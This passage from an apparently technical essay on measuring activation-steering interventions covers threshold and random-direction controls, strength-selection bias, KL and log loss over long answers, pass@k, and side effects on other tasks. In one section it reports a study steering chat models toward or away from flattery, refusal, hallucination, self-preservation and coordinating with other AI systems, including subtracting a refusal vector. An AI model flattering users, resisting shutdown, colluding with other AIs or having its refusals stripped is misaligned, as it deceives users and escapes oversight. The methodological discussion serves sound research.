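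Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this control in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*. They asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters whether chest X-rays showed pneumonia. With only two possible answers, changing the threshold for a "Yes" is equivalent to adding a constant to its logit. They built steering vectors from statements about pneumonia, from X-rays with and without it, and from affirmative and negative phrases with no medical content. The table gives MedGemma's F1 score, which combines the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of "Yes" answers that are correct.

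| Vector | F1, standard threshold | F1, threshold chosen on separate images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 | 0.891 |
| Statements about pneumonia | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| X-rays with and without pneumonia | 0.859 | 0.899 |
| Affirmative and negative phrases | 0.873 | 0.887 |

With a better threshold, the unmodified model diagnoses as well as it does with any of the three vectors, even though all three seem to help greatly at the standard threshold. The vector from the phrases also does as well as the medical vectors. The vector from statements about pneumonia beat 20 random directions of equal length, so that control alone would have been misleading. On another model, CheXOne, the results for all three vectors were within or near the range for random directions.

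The gain remained on the third model, NV-Reason. With chosen thresholds, F1 rose from 0.769 to 0.862 with the statements and 0.873 with the X-rays. The starting point was very low, since answering "Yes" for all 624 test images, 390 of which showed pneumonia, also scores 0.769. The unmodified model also put almost no probability on either "Yes" or "No", so part of the improvement may come from getting the model to answer in the required form.

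The same problem affects multiple-choice tests with lettered options. Gao, Peng and colleagues (*What Does Activation Steering Control?*, 2026) built vectors from questions about whether behaviour was taboo, normal or expected, with the answers always labelled A, B and C respectively. They then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With the original labels, the vectors moved the log-probability margin between the two contrasted answers by 4.63 in the intended direction. After relabelling, the shift towards the old letters was still 3.00 to 4.13, while the shift towards the intended meanings was −0.97 to 2.18.

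The letter preference remained even after Gao and colleagues subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length. On another set of moral judgements, the vectors' effect depended on the options' meanings instead of their letters, so it is worth relabelling the options for each task.

### The cost of picking the best strength

Even a perfect control can't correct for choosing the best strength on the test questions. Suppose that an intervention changes the correctness of 10 percent of 200 answers, and that each change is equally likely to be an improvement or a loss. With 20 such changes, the net gain has a standard error of √20 questions, so the standard error of the change in accuracy is

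√20 / 200 ≈ 2.2 percentage points

A sweep from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1, the range Højer and colleagues used on Mistral, tests 61 strengths. The largest of 61 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.3 standard errors above the mean, so if every strength were an independent try, the best would show a gain of about 5 points from noise alone.

Neighbouring strengths change many of the same answers, so the real figure is lower. If the 61 strengths were equivalent to 10 independent tries, the expected gain would be about 3.4 points, still larger than most gains later papers reported for reasoning vectors. Also choosing among layers, contrasts and prompts adds tries and raises the figure.

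The simplest remedy is to choose α on one set of questions and report the result at that α on another. When Raj did this for 109 steering interventions, the mean change in the target behaviour was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. Selection barely inflated the result because the effects were large and each sign of α had only four strengths to choose from. A 2-point gain is much less likely to recur on new questions if α was chosen from a curve that rises and falls irregularly.

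A paired test makes better use of the new questions. It counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are 20 of these among 200 questions, at least 15 must be improvements for a two-sided p-value below 0.05, a net gain of 5 percentage points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different questions would give a standard error of 5 points at 50 percent accuracy, more than twice the paired standard error.

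Qwen's gain of 19 questions on GSM8K in the near-replication could be due to chance. If 10 percent of its answers had changed between right and wrong, the standard error would be 11.5 questions, and the gain would be about 1.7 standard errors. The best of a dozen independent settings would reach that by chance on average, and the paper searched over settings for each method. A proper test would need the number of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, but the paper reports only accuracies.

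Reporting results at every strength tested helps readers judge a reported optimum. A broad rise across neighbouring strengths is more convincing than one high point between two low ones, although correlated noise can also produce a broad rise. Jung and colleagues report all six of their strengths, so readers can see that adding the vector had a reliable effect only at the two highest.

The control directions should go through the same search over the strength α as the steering vector. The researcher records the best accuracy for each random direction and compares these values with the steering vector's best. This accounts for the correlation between accuracies at different strengths without estimating it. With B random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 directions and 0.01 for 99.

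## How should the measurements be taken when answers are long and questions differ?

Most of the examples so far had a one-token answer and a fixed list of options. Even in those cases, the researcher's choice of which tokens to count can reverse the result. With longer answers, the result also depends on whose text the researcher scores, and averaging over tokens or questions can hide the most important changes.

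### Which tokens to count for a short answer

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "Yes". The candidate set contains "Yes" and "No", but the model can also begin its answer with other tokens, such as "It" or "Well".

| | Yes | No | Other tokens | "Yes" within the candidate set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| With the vector | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

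Over the whole vocabulary, the correct answer's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.15. Renormalised over the candidate set, it rises from 0.50 to 0.75. If m is the total probability of the candidate set, then

log P(c) = log m + log( P(c)/m )

The vector raised the last term, because "Yes" became more likely relative to "No", but it cut m from 0.80 to 0.20. KL divergence also depends on whether it is computed over the whole vocabulary or within the candidate set. If the tokens outside the set keep their probabilities relative to one another, KL is 0.95 nats over the whole vocabulary and 0.14 nats within the set.

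A fall in m may only mean that the model now begins its answer with different words, such as "It is, yes", or it may be the start of degenerate text. The renormalised probability is the same in both cases, so m should be reported beside it. A rise in m doesn't prove that the answers are better either. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) reports that listing the options in the prompt can raise their total probability without affecting accuracy.

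When the options are several tokens long, an option's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the distribution at each step must be properly normalised. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) shows how normalisation changed the results for DoLa, a method that contrasts the last layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. DoLa had raised LLaMA-7B's score on one version of TruthfulQA, which measures the share of probability given to the true answers among those listed, from 0.41 to 0.64. The original calculation had left out the softmax, and omitting it can favour or penalise longer answers. With the softmax, the score was 0.52. The gain on most of the other models was negligible, and Qwen 2 72B's score fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

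Even a correct calculation may not predict what the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the likeliest option at the first token with the answer in the full text, and found that the two often differed in instruction-tuned models. The first-token answer was also more sensitive to prompt format than the text answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that text answers generally scored better on MMLU than first-token answers.

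*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways first-token scoring can fail. The model may begin with a token that isn't one of the options, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a word that happens to match an option's letter, as in "A possible answer could be C", which is scored as A. The paper proposes writing the opening of the response for the model, so that the answer comes next. In steering experiments, this opening should be identical with and without the vector, and it's worth also checking a sample of freely written answers.

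### KL over a whole response

A model writes a long answer one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer y is the product of the probabilities at each step. The log of a product is a sum, so

log( P(y)/P_α(y) ) = Σ_t log( P(y_t | y_<t) / P_α(y_t | y_<t) )

where y_<t is the text before token t. Averaging over responses written by the unmodified model gives

KL(P‖P_α) = average over y from P of Σ_t KL_t

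Here KL_t is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions after the same preceding text. Researchers compute it by running both models over one fixed text and comparing their predictions at every position. Even small values, such as the earlier limit of 0.001 nats per token, add up over a long response, so researchers should state whether a reported KL is per token or per response.

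The formula uses text from the unmodified model. Text from the modified model gives the other direction, KL(P_α‖P), and the two can differ greatly over a long answer. Suppose the unmodified model starts with X 99 percent of the time and Y 1 percent, while the modified model chooses each half the time. The models agree after X, but after Y the modified model gets stuck in a loop, which adds 5 nats to that answer's divergence in either direction. Averaged over all answers, the loop adds 0.05 nats to KL(P‖P_α) and 2.5 nats to KL(P_α‖P), because the modified model chooses Y 50 times as often.

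| Text written by | KL at the first token | KL from later tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.64 | 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Modified model | 1.61 | 0.50 × 5 = 2.50 | 4.11 |

The unmodified model's text almost never reaches the loop, so measurements taken on it miss most of the damage. Text from the modified model shows what users would receive.

A third choice is a reference solution written by a person or another model. Every intervention is then scored on the same tokens, so the log losses can be compared directly. But there are usually many good ways to write a solution, and a vector that made the model prefer a different correct method would raise the log loss on the reference.

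The sum of KL_t estimates the whole-response KL only if the text is a random sample from the model. If the text was generated by always choosing the most likely token, KL_t still shows where the models' predictions differ, but the sum does not estimate the whole-response KL.

### The modified text's log loss under the unmodified model

A common check on steered text is to ask how surprising the unmodified model finds it. The average log loss is

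−E_{P_α}[log P(y)] = H(P_α) + KL(P_α‖P)

The cross-entropy of the modified model's text under the unmodified model equals the modified model's entropy plus KL(P_α‖P). This follows from writing −log P as −log P_α + log(P_α/P) and averaging under P_α. A fall in entropy can therefore hide a rise in KL when only the cross-entropy is measured.

In the earlier four-answer example, the unmodified probabilities are 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, and the entropy is 1.28. Suppose an intervention puts 0.97 on the second answer and 0.01 on each of the others. Entropy falls to 0.17 and KL(P_α‖P) is 0.77, so the cross-entropy, which is their sum, is 0.94. Because this is below 1.28, the steered output looks more natural than the unmodified model's own output, even though nearly all its probability is on one answer. Repetitive text can score well for the same reason, because the unmodified model also assigns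 high probability to repetition.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* found this cross-entropy to be lowest near the best strength for most of its methods, with P taken from a model instructed to behave well. The steered models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, had a system prompt telling them to be dishonest or dismissive, and the vector had to counteract it. KL from P should therefore fall as the steering succeeds.

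The study also scored the well-behaved model's own responses in the same way, as a baseline. A steered response that scores well below this baseline is more predictable than normal text, which suggests lost variety. The researchers scored only the first 50 tokens of each response, which makes responses of different lengths comparable but leaves out most of a long one. Adding a compassion vector uniformly at high strength increased the average response length from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The researchers measured repetition separately, in multi-turn conversations, and the uniform method produced the most.

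### When a few tokens decide the answer

Most tokens in a worked solution are nearly determined by the preceding text, so the mean KL over all of them is a poor measure of the change at the few that are not. For example, a mean of 0.01 nats over 100 tokens could come from 0.01 nats at every token, which could change many choices between tokens with similar probabilities. It could also come from 1 nat at one token and zero elsewhere, which can directly change at most one choice.

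Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this effect on 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. For a given model and set of texts, the share of positions where the most likely token changed grew roughly as the square root of the mean KL, but the constant of proportionality varied fourfold between models and texts. On GSM8K, where a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence, the most likely token changed at fewer positions than on ordinary text with the same KL.

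Total variation, which is half the sum of |P(x) − P_α(x)| over all tokens, was more consistent. Averaged over positions, it was close to the share of changed tokens, with a median ratio of 1.05. This may not hold for steering, because compression moved the top two tokens closer together about as often as it moved them apart, whereas a steering vector may push consistently one way. Changed tokens are easy to count directly.

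In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much a few tokens can matter. They had a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model write solutions to mathematics problems. At each position, they computed the cross-entropy of its next-token distribution under an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. If the cross-entropy exceeded a fixed threshold and was also far above its average over the previous 64 tokens, the large model chose that one token, and the small model then continued the solution.

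The table gives averages over six sets of problems, with eight sampled solutions per problem.

| Tokens chosen by the large model | Share of tokens | Accuracy (%) | Problems with at least one correct solution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.0 | 36.0 |
| Random positions | 25% | 26.4 | 55.2 |
| Start of the solution | 25% | 25.7 | 58.4 |
| High disagreement | about 4% | 29.1 | 61.4 |
| High disagreement | about 13% | 52.4 | 80.0 |
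| All | 100% | 78.1 | 87.3 |

Replacing about 4 percent of tokens at well-chosen positions did more than replacing 25 percent at random. With 13 percent replaced, the small model beat a version of itself trained for reasoning, which scored 43.4. The disagreement was very unevenly spread across tokens, with a Gini coefficient of 0.936, where 0 means every token has an equal share and 1 means one token accounts for all of it. It was concentrated near the start of the solution, and words used to plan or check the work, such as "first", "wait" and "therefore", were heavily over-represented.

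Shen and colleagues also report that disagreement was high where the small model was uncertain. Part of this overlap follows from the identity above, because their cross-entropy includes the small model's entropy. Entropy is still a useful guide, since replacing about 8 percent of tokens, at positions chosen by entropy alone, raised accuracy to 65.8 percent.

This experiment shows that a small average change can have a large effect on the final answer if it occurs at the right positions. It replaces tokens with better ones from a stronger model, so it doesn't show that a steering vector could achieve the same gains. For steering, I would report the share of total KL that comes from the 1 percent of positions with the highest KL, and read those positions in context.

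A large KL at one position doesn't prove that the position matters to the final answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions with each of their 20 most likely first tokens and measured how often the final answer was correct. The instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave nearly all the probability to one token, but it was about as accurate when it started with the others. So a vector that changed its first token could produce a KL of several nats without changing accuracy. The choice mattered more in the base version, where accuracy fell from 70 percent with the most likely token to 55 percent with the twentieth. The same test can be run at any position by forcing each alternative token, letting the model finish several times, and comparing the results.

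### What replaces correct-answer probability?

For a long answer, the closest equivalent to correct-answer probability is the total probability of all responses that end in the right answer. This total can't be added up directly, but if k of n sampled solutions are correct, k/n estimates it. With eight samples and a true probability of 0.5, the standard error is 0.18, which is large for one question but becomes small in the average over several hundred. Log loss is harder to estimate this way because a question with no correct samples would give an infinite value.

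The share of questions with at least one correct sample is a different measurement from accuracy. If each of eight samples is correct with probability p, at least one is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8, which rises from 0.34 to 0.57 as p goes from 0.05 to 0.10 but hardly changes once p is above 0.5. The share and accuracy can move in opposite directions. When Shen and colleagues replaced about 6 percent of the tokens of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 75.4 to 72.0 percent, while the share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 93 to 97 percent.

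A cheaper method is to fix a reasoning text, add a phrase such as "The answer is", and read off the probability of the correct answer with and without the vector. This needs no sampling, and the result changes smoothly with strength. It measures only the last step, though. With r for a reasoning text,

P_α(correct) = Σ_r P_α(r) · P_α(correct | r)

Fixing r leaves only the second factor, the probability of the correct answer given r. Suppose 40 percent of a model's reasoning texts are sound, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98 after a sound text and 0.02 after a flawed one. The overall probability of a correct answer is about 0.40. A vector that makes 60 percent of the texts sound raises it to about 0.60, but the probability after any fixed text doesn't change. The fixed-text method would have missed the gains in the GSM8K transcripts from Højer's experiment, where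 the vector changed a step in the working.

The fixed-text method is therefore better for locating an effect than for measuring its size. If accuracy over samples rises and the fixed-text probability doesn't, the vector has changed the reasoning. If both rise, the vector may only have changed how the model gets an answer from its reasoning. Adding the vector only during the reasoning in one run, and only during the answer in another, separates the two effects more directly.

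Entropy can likewise be computed per token or over final answers. Per-token entropy mostly reflects the many ways to word a solution. Entropy over sampled final answers, with equivalent answers grouped together, measures the model's uncertainty about the result.

### When the intervention helps some questions and harms others

An average gain may be a small gain everywhere or a large gain on most questions and a loss on the rest. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how often the second happens with Llama 2-7B-Chat. It used 36 sets of questions with two possible answers, each about a behaviour such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each set, it built a difference-of-means vector from 250 pairs, added it at layer 13 with α = 1, and tested it on 500 other questions. The measurement was the change in

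logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

The average change over all the sets was positive, but the vector moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across sets. The study also tried seven kinds of prompt for building the vectors, and the share was between 29 and 43 percent for each. Its shorter predecessor, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), gives the same range. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) also found that vectors often steer in the opposite direction on individual questions.

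Even in the six sets where steering worked best, it shifted between 9.5 and 22.5 percent of questions the wrong way. The average changes in these sets were 2.12 to 3.15, enough to multiply the odds of the intended answer by 8 to 23. If the changes follow a normal distribution and a third of them go the wrong way, the average is only 0.43 standard deviations above zero.

In these figures, a change of −0.01 in the logit difference counts as the wrong direction just as a change of −3 does, and neither changes the model's answer unless the difference crosses zero. The logit difference is also a candidate-set measurement, so it does not capture how much probability moves from both answers to other tokens.

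The failures were partly predictable. A vector worked more reliably when the activation differences averaged to make it pointed in similar directions, which a researcher can check before steering. It was harder to predict which questions would get worse answers. Vectors built from different kinds of prompt tended to succeed on the same sets of questions, but often not on the same questions within a set.

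A plot with one point per question makes such a mixture visible. The horizontal axis shows the correct answer's log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), in the unmodified model, and the vertical axis shows the same quantity with the vector added. Log odds avoid the uneven scale of probabilities. Points on the diagonal are questions where the log odds didn't change. A band of points above the diagonal and parallel to it means a similar gain on every question, while two separate clouds suggest that the vector affects two types of question differently. If the points form a few horizontal lines, the output no longer depends much on the question.

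Counts of answers gained and lost should appear beside the plot. Dutta and colleagues found that 12 to 30 percent of GSM8K answers flipped between right and wrong in some of their quantised models. They left out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised their counts on multiple-choice tests by another 20 to 40 percent. Those changes don't affect accuracy, but they show how much the intervention disturbed the model.

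The definition of a correct answer also affects these counts. Shen and colleagues report that, out of 400 problems, replacing 13 percent of tokens led the model to solve 152 it had previously failed and fail 3 it had previously solved. They counted a problem as solved if any of its eight samples was correct, so a problem that fell from eight correct samples to one would not appear as a loss.

Sampled answers also change without any intervention. If a model gets every question right half the time, two runs of the unmodified model will differ in correctness on about half the questions. Sorting the questions by the first run would make the second seem to fix half of the wrong answers and break half of the right ones. A vector with no effect would therefore seem to help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. The remedy is to run the unmodified model twice, sort the questions by the first run,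 and compare the steered model with the second.

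## Does a gain on one task mean that the model is better?

"The intervention improved the model" can mean that the model's score on a task rose, that it gained an ability it had lacked, or that it got better at something without getting worse at anything else. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | Measurements that bear on it |
|---|---|
| The score on the task rose | Accuracy and log loss on new questions, compared with matched controls |
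| The model gained an ability | Share of problems solved at least once in many attempts; the unmodified model's score with a better prompt or less random sampling |
| Nothing else was lost | KL and log loss on unrelated text; accuracy on other tasks; freely written answers |

KL on the task itself supports none of these claims, because it measures only how far the answers moved. Entropy is most useful for judging ability. If entropy falls, and the gain disappears when both the steered and unmodified models always choose their most likely token, the intervention has probably just made the model more consistent.

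### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

The largest gains come from trained vectors rather than vectors computed from contrasting examples. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze a model's weights and added one vector, initially zero, after each layer. The model wrote 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program checked the final answers. Training then adjusted the vectors to make correct solutions more likely. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors together have only about 100,000 parameters.

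The table gives average accuracy in percent over six other sets of mathematics problems.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, sampled at temperature 1 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Unmodified, always choosing the top token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| With trained vectors, sampled | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights trained, sampled | 43.8 | 26.4 |

When answers were sampled, the vectors gave about 96 percent of the gain from training all the weights. The evidence that the score rose is strong, because the gains are many times larger than those from the reasoning vectors discussed earlier and nobody used the test problems to choose a steering strength.

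However, sampling understates the accuracy that the unmodified models can reach without training. Always choosing the top token raises their accuracy by 10.5 points for Qwen and 9.8 for Llama, which is 37 percent of the vectors' gain on Qwen and 70 percent on Llama. Much of Llama's improvement could therefore come from sharpening. On Qwen, the vectors still add 17.8 points when both versions always choose the top token.

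A single vector can do nearly as well as the full set. The vector at layer 15 of Qwen scored 39.2 percent under sampling. When the model always chose the most likely token, that vector scored 43.9 percent, slightly above the full set's 42.6, though layer 15 was the best of 28 layers. Sinii and colleagues infer that one vector can act on the right mechanisms but can't lower the entropy enough by itself.

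### The effect of one opening word

The vector after Qwen's last layer raised accuracy from 14.3 to 29.4 percent. No later layer processes this vector, so it acts directly on the logits. It promoted the token "To" the most, mainly at the very start of the solution.

To test whether this mattered, Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to each prompt and ran the unmodified model. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the last-layer vector's gain and more than a third of the gain from all 28 vectors. On Llama, the favoured token was "Step" and the effect was smaller, but with greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt raised accuracy more than the last-layer vector did, perhaps because the vector also disturbs the rest of the solution.

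Measuring KL at each position could help detect such an effect, because KL should be large at the first token. The researcher can then give the unmodified model the same opening and see how much of the gain remains.

Vectors at other layers must do more than this. A single vector at layer 16 reached 40.1 percent. The vector at the second-to-last layer also promoted "To", but it favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution" too, which may keep the model from finishing too early.

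### A gain from shorter solutions

In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) computed a vector, without training it, from the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes long solutions and often stops to recheck them. The vector was the average activation at the start of paragraphs containing words such as "wait" or "verify", minus the average for other paragraphs. Subtracting it from the model's activations discourages rechecking.

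Most of these paragraphs were unreliable examples. The researchers restarted the model ten times from the start of each of the 541 paragraphs, and only 36 led to the behaviour at least eight times. They kept those 36 and removed the parts of the vector that mostly represented the question's subject.

The vector raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.8 to 78.4 percent and shortened the average solution from 1,547 to 1,008 words. Asking the model to reflect less instead gave 67.2 percent. The same vector raised the accuracy of two related models from 66.2 to 81.6 percent and from 72.6 to 81.2 percent.

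Zhuang and colleagues report that they chose the strength, α = −100, on held-out data. But they chose the eight-in-ten cut-off from a sweep on the MATH-500 questions, and their published strength sweeps also use those questions. Any tuning on these questions can't explain most of the gain, because the standard error would be √200/500, or 2.8 points, even if the vector had changed the correctness of 200 of the 500 answers. The choice of cut-off matters more for the 5-point lead over SEAL, an earlier method that keeps all 541 paragraph starts.

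The length limit is a more serious problem. The main test cut off any solution that reached 4,096 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the unmodified model scored only 18.2 percent and the steered model 50.4. The shorter limit must have cut off many solutions that would have been correct, and the longer one may still have cut off some. When that happens, a vector that shortens solutions raises accuracy by letting the model finish more of them. Azizi and colleagues' vector more than halved the length of solutions from a related 7-billion-parameter model, but accuracy on MATH500 rose by only 0.2 points. Raising the limit until the model finishes nearly every solution would show how much of the 17.6-point gain remains.

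### New ability or better use of an old one?

An activation intervention doesn't change the weights, so the steered model can only do what those weights could already do with a suitable input. But the vector might supply an input that no ordinary prompt would produce, so the ability could still be new.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski et al., 2025) found that trained vectors often came close to full training on GSM8K and MATH, and concluded that the model already had the necessary skills. This argument assumes that a vector can only amplify features the model already has, which is the point in dispute. The scores also mix ability with format. An untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama went from 1.08 to 70.36 percent on GSM8K, but an answer counted only if the model put it in a specified box, so the starting score is weak evidence about whether Llama could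 do the arithmetic.

A more direct test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has 100 problems. The unmodified model solves 60 of them with probability 0.30 per attempt, 20 with probability 0.02, and the other 20 never. Intervention A raises the probability to 0.70 on the first 60 problems and lowers it to zero on the next 20. Intervention B also raises it to 0.70 on the first 60, but makes it 0.02 on each of the other 40.

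| | Accuracy with one attempt | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 18% | 80% |
| Intervention A | 42% | 60% |
| Intervention B | 43% | nearly 100% |

The two interventions result in nearly the same accuracy, but with A the model can no longer solve 20 problems that it used to solve occasionally, while with B it can sometimes solve 20 that it couldn't before.

Most evidence on pass@k comes from reinforcement learning that changes the weights. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) cites a finding from several model families and tasks that such training can raise single-attempt accuracy while lowering pass@k for large k. The effect on pass@k depends on how the training is done. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@32 when applied to a model already trained on worked solutions to the same problems, but raised both accuracy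 and pass@32 when applied to the checkpoint from before that stage. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a curriculum designed to extend the range of problems the model could solve raised pass@256, while ordinary training brought limited gains or losses.

A model may have learned something new even if its pass@k falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts while others stopped being solvable. Counting the problems gained and lost is therefore more informative than comparing totals. Lucky guesses also matter with this many attempts. If a problem has 1,000 possible answers, random guessing has about a 23 percent chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 attempts.

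There is much less evidence of this kind for steering vectors. On the smaller test sets, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* averaged accuracy over 32 attempts, which estimates the success rate of one attempt more precisely but doesn't measure pass@32. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) reports the same pattern for one, two, four and eight attempts. But it uses steering as part of reinforcement learning, and eight attempts are too few to find problems that a model rarely solves.

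Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, approached the question differently. They let a base model write a solution while a reasoning model derived from it ran alongside. Where the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations selected one of 5 to 15 vectors, for steps such as checking a result, and the researchers added that vector to the base model. They then measured

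share of gap recovered = (steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base)

using accuracy on mathematics problems. The share averaged about 76 percent when the reasoning model came from reinforcement learning, but only 11 percent when it had learned by imitating another model's solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation adds new ones. The reasoning model still chose when to intervene and which vector to add, so the base model did not achieve these scores by itself.

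Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found a similar contrast in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. One fixed vector per layer recovered over 85 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks, but this method worked much less well when the model to be imitated had not been trained with reinforcement learning.

The simplest explanation for most of these gains is that the model makes better use of abilities it already has, especially since one opening word can produce so much of the effect. But a model can have a representation without being able to use it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) computed a vector for backtracking from a base model's activations. The vector made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model.

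### What steering cost on other tasks

The mathematics results don't show what else the vectors changed. Raj examined this question using difference-of-means vectors aimed at seven behaviours in four chat models: flattery, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, self-preservation, preferring immediate rewards and coordinating with other AI systems. Raj scored each behaviour by the probability of the answer that showed it, renormalised over two answer options.

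Raj chose the layer for each behaviour using only the behaviour scores. Raj then chose the strength that changed the behaviour most within a limit on accuracy lost on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), and tested that same strength on new questions. Among the cases with a usable strength, the behavioural effect held and the accuracy loss stayed within the limit in 37.5 percent at a limit of 1 percentage point, 72.7 percent at 3 points and 76.8 percent at 5 points. At 3 points, both conditions were met in 12 of 14 cases for Qwen2.5 but only 8 of 14 for Mistral.

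On the new questions, the mean behavioural gain was 0.124, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.105 to 0.144. Raj compared each of the 109 distinct interventions with 20 random directions of the same length, 20 flipped-label vectors and 20 random directions with about the same KL on prompts about the other behaviours. Each type of control had an average effect between −0.011 and 0.014 on every model. The steering vector's effect was above the 97.5th percentile for random directions in 105 of the 109 cases, for KL-matched directions in 92 and for flipped-label vectors in 79, so the direction mattered for most of these interventions. The count may be lower for flipped-label vectors because some happen to resemble the steering vector and others its opposite, which makes their effects vary more.

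The damage appeared on tests that Raj had not used to limit the intervention's strength. With the 3-point limit, perplexity (the exponential of the log loss) on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 percent on average, which corresponds to a rise in log loss of about 0.064 nats. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average, far more than the 3 points permitted on the protected tests.

Only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear fall on GSM8K, but some of the other 42 may also have done harm, because each condition used just 64 questions. If a vector changed the correctness of 13 answers, the standard error would be √13/64, or 5.6 points, so a real loss of 10 points could easily go undetected. The average across conditions is more reliable, although they all used the same questions.

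The protected tests missed this damage, perhaps because all three are multiple choice, whereas GSM8K requires a full solution, in which one mistake can make the answer wrong. A limit on lost accuracy therefore protects accuracy only on the kinds of task used to set it.

Steering one behaviour can also change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured these side effects across 67 behaviours on three models and found them widespread. They were also asymmetric, so steering behaviour X could change Y more than steering Y changed X. The similarity between two vectors explained at most 23 percent of these effects, so comparing vectors can't replace running the model.

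### From multiple choice to free text

Raj also had the models write answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. A language model rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, without being told which intervention had produced the answer.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unmodified | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
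| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Flattery changed as intended in both directions. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it didn't increase them. Adding the hallucination vector raised the hallucination score about as much as subtracting it did, which suggests that the disturbance itself made the answers less accurate.

These ratings leave out the worst failures. Raj excluded 12 of the 288 sets of three answers because at least one answer in each was still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1. A multiple-choice test would not have revealed this problem.

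The effects also weakened on questions about a different subject. Raj built flattery vectors from questions about either language research or politics, then tested them on the other subject. Among the nine conditions with a clear gain on the original subject, the median intervention kept 46.5 percent of that gain on the other.

### Would a vector that improves accuracy cost as much?

Raj steered behaviours such as flattery and did not try to make answers more correct, so applying the results to vectors meant to improve accuracy is an inference. A vector trained on mathematics would presumably not lower GSM8K accuracy as Raj's did, but it might harm writing or factual recall. Sinii et al. and Zhuang et al. evaluated their vectors on mathematics, so we can't tell from their accuracies whether the vectors harmed other abilities.

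Interventions often reduce performance somewhere, but they don't have to. The proof that steering raises overall log loss assumes a model that already predicts perfectly. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) limited how far activations could move along one direction, to stop models from drifting away from their usual assistant persona. A few of the many settings it tried slightly improved scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence.

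A prompt is another useful comparison, since it may achieve the same effect with less damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, measuring side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other qualities. Side effects generally grew as the models expressed the target concept more strongly. Any activation method that elicited the concept more strongly than a written prompt also caused more side effects overall. These targets were also concepts, so the result doesn't rule out a better trade-off for vectors trained to produce correct answers.

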